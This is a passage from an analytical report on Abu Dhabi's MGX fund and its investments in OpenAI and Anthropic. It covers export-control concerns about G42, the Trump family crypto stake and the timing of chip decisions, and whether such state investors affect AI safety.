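- Inception42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools, and the two companies will build products for large organisations there.

The partnerships also covered energy, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), which adds that funds in the region were reportedly discussing the new round at the time. MGX's two founders were therefore becoming OpenAI's customers and distributors in the same week that MGX paid for new shares.

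The public evidence does not establish that one deal was a condition of the other, though the timing raises the suspicion. MGX was discussing the round by early October, and OpenAI had worked with G42 for years. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to want the agreements, which offer it a government customer and a local partner to find more. Over time, the agreements could matter more than the shares. If OpenAI offended Abu Dhabi, it might lose both a source of money and a market. Abu Dhabi would also have something to lose once its officials relied on OpenAI's models for routine work.

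MGX's investments in rival labs strengthen its bargaining position, since it can put its money into Anthropic or SpaceX if it dislikes OpenAI's terms. They also create a risk that confidential information will pass between competitors. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman said under oath that the company had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. MGX co-led a round for Anthropic, and it is not public whether OpenAI treats that investment as passive. If it does not, MGX may have lost access to information that investors who haven't backed competitors still receive.

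MGX's leverage is limited because many other investors want shares in these companies. About two dozen joined the March round alongside the large technology companies, and the University of California's endowment, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz all held talks about the autumn one. In March, OpenAI also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion. Replacing MGX would have been easy in the spring of 2026 but harder in November, when one adviser told the *Financial Times* that not a single wealthy client was interested.

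MGX also makes money only if the labs do well. If it refused to invest when the market was weak, or pressed OpenAI into a decision that drove away customers or staff, the shares it already owned would lose value. Its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX would offset only part of that loss. Once OpenAI is listed, it will be able to sell shares to anyone, which should make it less dependent on MGX unless public investors are as reluctant as private ones were this autumn.

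## What do security and safety analysts fear, and what is said in reply?

Members of Congress, the chief executive of a rival lab and writers on AI safety have raised concerns about Emirati money in AI, but their concerns differ. Most of the criticism from Congress is about American chips going to Abu Dhabi. Other critics object to Emirati shares in frontier labs. The money MGX promised to the American joint venture, and probably never paid, gets much less attention.

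### Could American technology reach China?

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. He also asked the department to consider adding the company and 13 affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Citing documents his committee had reviewed, he wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had links to a network of companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. For example, Xiao was executive director of the Beijing subsidiary of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware developer DarkMatter.

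Gallagher described two ways for technology to leak. G42 could pass American hardware or software to its Chinese affiliates, or a blacklisted company such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, could rent G42's cloud services and run its work on advanced chips that never left the UAE. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), named OpenAI, Microsoft and Dell as American partners of G42 that were vulnerable to theft directed by the Chinese Communist Party. That July, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Biden administration for a classified briefing, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

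Later press reports made more serious allegations, but they rest on intelligence that outsiders can't check. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites a *Financial Times* article as evidence that G42 supplied American technology that improved Chinese missiles. The newspaper called it "UAE technology" in its headline, and the difference matters because American export controls mainly cover American technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that the United States had intercepted communications showing that China aimed to steal technology and algorithms through its relationship with G42. This is evidence of what China wanted, but it doesn't show that G42 agreed to help or that the plan worked.

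G42 replies that it has pulled out of China. The Senate Democrats doubt this, because G42 reportedly moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. In 2024, Bloomberg identified the new manager of G42's China fund as Lunate, which is also in Abu Dhabi. The transfer may have ended G42's own interest in the Chinese companies, but it would do little to reassure anyone worried about Abu Dhabi's overall ties to China.

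In February 2026 G42 also announced a framework for keeping American chips secure, as part of Pax Silica, a State Department programme to protect the AI supply chain. The Senate Democrats object that this lets G42 help define the standards for its own purchases.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave G42 access to advanced chips without individual licences. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the department in August that it had reportedly overruled its career staff, who had warned that the technology could end up in China. The department had moved the UAE into a group of close trading partners that includes Britain and Australia. According to Warren, the UAE is the only member of the group that belongs to none of the international agreements that coordinate export controls.

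The decision also reduced the department's leverage. If G42 or the UAE broke a promise, the department could no longer just refuse the next licence. It would have to change the rule, which is slower and would cause more diplomatic offence.

Supporters of the chip deals can reply that a country which builds its AI industry on American chips has more to lose by helping China. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the United States can detect a leak and is willing to cut off supplies in response.

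All of this is about chips in Abu Dhabi. An investor in an American data centre would have a much harder time getting technology to China:

- **Chips.** The chips would be in a building in Texas or Ohio, and shipping them abroad would be an export under American law. A minority owner could not order this, and thousands of missing chips would be hard to hide.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They would be on machines that Oracle or OpenAI operates. A part-owner might influence which contractors maintain the building, which is a possible route for a spy, but owning shares does not come with a password.
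- **Research.** Knowledge of how to train models mostly spreads through briefings, joint projects and people changing jobs. MGX has no known right to technical briefings from OpenAI.

G42 has a partnership with OpenAI under which a G42 subsidiary will build products with the lab, and this creates more technical contact than MGX's shares do. So the security case against MGX as a funder of American data centres is fairly weak, as long as American officials enforce the rules.

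### Dependence on an authoritarian state

In July 2025 *WIRED* published an internal message in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote candidly about the risk of taking Gulf money and told employees that the company would seek it. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei thought the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

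Amodei intended to accept only investments that were "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors would have no formal leverage. He wrote that an investor who might join future rounds would still have "some soft power", making its requests a bit harder to refuse. He also worried that the largest sums might not be available without further concessions. In his view, AI companies were in a "race to the bottom", in which those with closer ties to the Middle East gained an advantage. He would have preferred that none of them took part, but Anthropic could not stop the others.

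On the moral objection, Amodei accepted in the memo that the investment would benefit "dictators", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026).

Amodei had a reason to play down these risks, so his description of soft power is worth taking seriously. But it was a prediction of how an investor might behave, made before MGX had joined any of Anthropic's funding rounds. The prediction applies equally to OpenAI, which has raised money from MGX more often.

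Anthropic accepted MGX's money in February 2026 and again in May, the month it published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. The Intercept contrasted this argument with the record of the UAE, which bans political parties and scores 18 out of 100 with Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE was "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance" and that Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism looked cynical. Anthropic declined to comment. The Intercept itself thought MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited.

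Anthropic has probably become less dependent on investors like MGX since it went public in November 2026, because it can now sell shares to the public.

OpenAI can't yet do that. This autumn, UAE funds discussed investing half of what OpenAI was trying to raise, but that sum was only about 1.5% of what the company had committed to spend on chips and data centres. Emirati money therefore covers a small part of OpenAI's long-term needs, but it can matter a great deal when other investors hesitate.

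Stargate UAE raises a separate concern about dependence on Emirati compute. In May 2025 Senate Democrats criticised the Gulf chip deals for moving American technology and jobs abroad in exchange for "illusory promises of foreign investment". A government can cut off power to a data centre on its territory, seize the machines, or threaten to do either. But at one gigawatt, the finished site would be a tenth the size of the campus that OpenAI agreed to lease from SB Energy in August. Losing it would hurt customers in the region more than it would hurt OpenAI's ability to train models.

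For data centres in the United States, by contrast, MGX has leverage only before it pays, or when the owners need more money to finish. Once it has paid for part of a building in Texas, it can't move the building, and the American government could freeze its stake in a dispute.

### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that the Trump family helped found. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the sale a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Weiss (2026, *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*). The buyer reportedly paid $250 million up front, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities tied to the family of Steve Witkoff,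 Trump's Middle East envoy.

MGX was not the reported buyer, but two people with ties to it joined World Liberty's board after the sale: Peng Xiao, who sits on MGX's board, and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, who attended MGX's board meeting in October 2026.

MGX's own link to World Liberty is a separate deal. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using World Liberty's new stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuer puts the dollars it receives in safe investments and keeps the interest for as long as people hold the tokens. The payment raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return on the money backing Binance's tokens would generate $80 million a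 year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

The government decisions that critics connect to these payments came over the following 14 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty |
| 21 January 2025 | Stargate's partners name MGX as a funder |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces MGX's $2 billion payment in USD1 |
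| Mid-May 2025 | Commerce Department drops the previous limits on chip exports; the US and UAE reach a preliminary deal for 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao |
| November 2025 | Commerce Department approves chips for G42 |
| July 2026 | Commerce Department gives G42 licence-free access |

The Senate Democrats' report lists ten decisions that benefited the UAE, including several of these, but not MGX's place in Stargate. Stargate's partners announced MGX's role only five days after the World Liberty sale, but the companies chose their own funders. The complaint is mainly about chips for Abu Dhabi. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren also accused the Commerce Department of "promising favorable treatment for MGX",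 but she did not explain what the treatment would be.

World Liberty and the White House deny any exchange of favours. David Wachsman, a World Liberty spokesperson, called the claim that the sale affected chip policy "100% false", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). A White House spokesperson said that Trump's children managed his assets in a trust and that there were "no conflicts of interest". Trump said of the sale, "I don't know about it", and added that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

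A trust managed by a president's children can keep him out of daily business, but his family can still gain from it, and he can know roughly where the money comes from. Accounts of Witkoff's role conflict. A person close to him told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took no part in the negotiations over G42, although officials briefed him on them. Two Democratic senators wrote that he had advocated chip exports to the UAE.

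The documents and press reports establish the order of events, but not that anyone offered policy in return for money. The press investigation that prompted the two senators' letter found no evidence of an explicit bargain, according to CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*. But the investigation came out before the 49% stake became public, so it did not account for the largest payment.

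The chip decisions have other possible explanations. The administration approved chips for Saudi companies on the same day in November 2025, which Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty can't explain. A *Wall Street Journal* headline described the July 2026 decision as a reward for the UAE's support of the American war in Iran. Neither explanation rules out improper influence, since officials can have several motives. To show an exchange, investigators would need more direct evidence, such as messages linking the stake to the chip decisions or testimony from officials who received instructions.

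A constitutional challenge might not need that proof, because the Constitution forbids federal officeholders from accepting benefits from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without Congress's consent, whether or not they do anything in return. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised this rule in a February letter to the federal prosecutor in Delaware, where one of the buyer's companies is registered (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats, 2026). *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued on similar grounds in October. World Liberty says it follows all American laws. A court would still have to decide whether buying part of a family company counts as a benefit to the president, and whether a competitor's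 shareholder has the right to sue.

Congressional inquiries have been limited because Democrats were in the minority. Khanna asked World Liberty for 16 categories of records, including some on the Binance deal, according to the news site Yellow. Other House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five senior Democrats, including Warren, asked the Republican chairmen of their committees to hold hearings.

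That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, according to Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026). Their committees will then be able to subpoena documents and testimony. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who led the request to the inspector general, has already said she plans to investigate as chair of the House subcommittee that oversees export controls, according to her office's *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026).

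The inquiries also matter for MGX's American investments. The best answer to fears about a foreign owner is that American law applies to data centres in the United States, but this is less reassuring if the president's family earns money from a business that MGX's chairman has helped to finance.

### Do investors like MGX make AI less safe?

People who worry about catastrophic accidents or misuse of AI fear that more money could speed up the development of dangerous models, make it harder for a lab to slow down, or give a few people too much power. These arguments are mainly about shares in AI developers, though money for data centres could also speed up development.

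MGX's commitment to the Stargate joint venture probably did little to speed up AI development, because OpenAI went on to secure more compute than the original plan promised, apparently without MGX's planned investment. That investment could have had a large effect. If the partners had put in 10% of the cost, as one early plan proposed, MGX's reported $7 billion would have supported about $70 billion of construction, or 1.4 gigawatts of data centres at the partners' own prices.

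The purchase of OpenAI shares in November 2026 is a better candidate. If the UAE group had not taken part, OpenAI might have had to delay chip orders or accept an even lower price for its shares.

It is harder to judge whether investors weaken a lab's freedom to slow down. Suppose OpenAI found a serious safety problem in a new model and wanted to delay its release by six months. It would lose revenue during the delay but still owe payments on its data centres, so it would need more money from investors just as it was giving them bad news. OpenAI's directors have to put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions, but that rule doesn't provide the money for those payments. OpenAI would face this pressure even if MGX made no threats, and would also face it if the investor were an American pension fund.

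Some safety writers doubt that a lab's formal protections would survive this kind of pressure. *What could be more topical on the EAF* is a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI risk write. It includes a summary of one such argument, that Anthropic's governance and investment structures were unlikely to hold and that people considering a job there should treat it as a normal lab racing to build more capable models. The criticism is of Anthropic's whole arrangement, not of MGX in particular.

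*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) describes the company's investors as a possible source of pressure to settle during the March 2026 standoff, but reports that some held opposite views. A lab with dozens of shareholders who disagree has more room to make its own decision than one that depends on a single backer.

A state investor could be more patient than a private one, though MGX has less of this advantage now that it manages outside investors' money. MGX also has aims beyond profit, because Abu Dhabi wants its own AI industry. If OpenAI slowed down for safety reasons, MGX might accept lower returns for a while but object to a delay in bringing new models to the UAE.

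The concern about power is more specific to MGX, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also runs a national security apparatus. *The Intercept* cites a 2020 investigation by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that connected him and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used for surveillance, according to *The New York Times*. A former G42 engineer told *WIRED* that AI analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. More capable models could do this work better and with fewer people.

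However, a government that wanted to use AI against its critics would gain more from access to those models as a customer, or from its own supply of chips, than from owning 1% of OpenAI. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, as any business customer might. The shares would be useful to such a government if they made a lab reluctant to investigate or cut off a customer whose government was also helping to pay for its next model.
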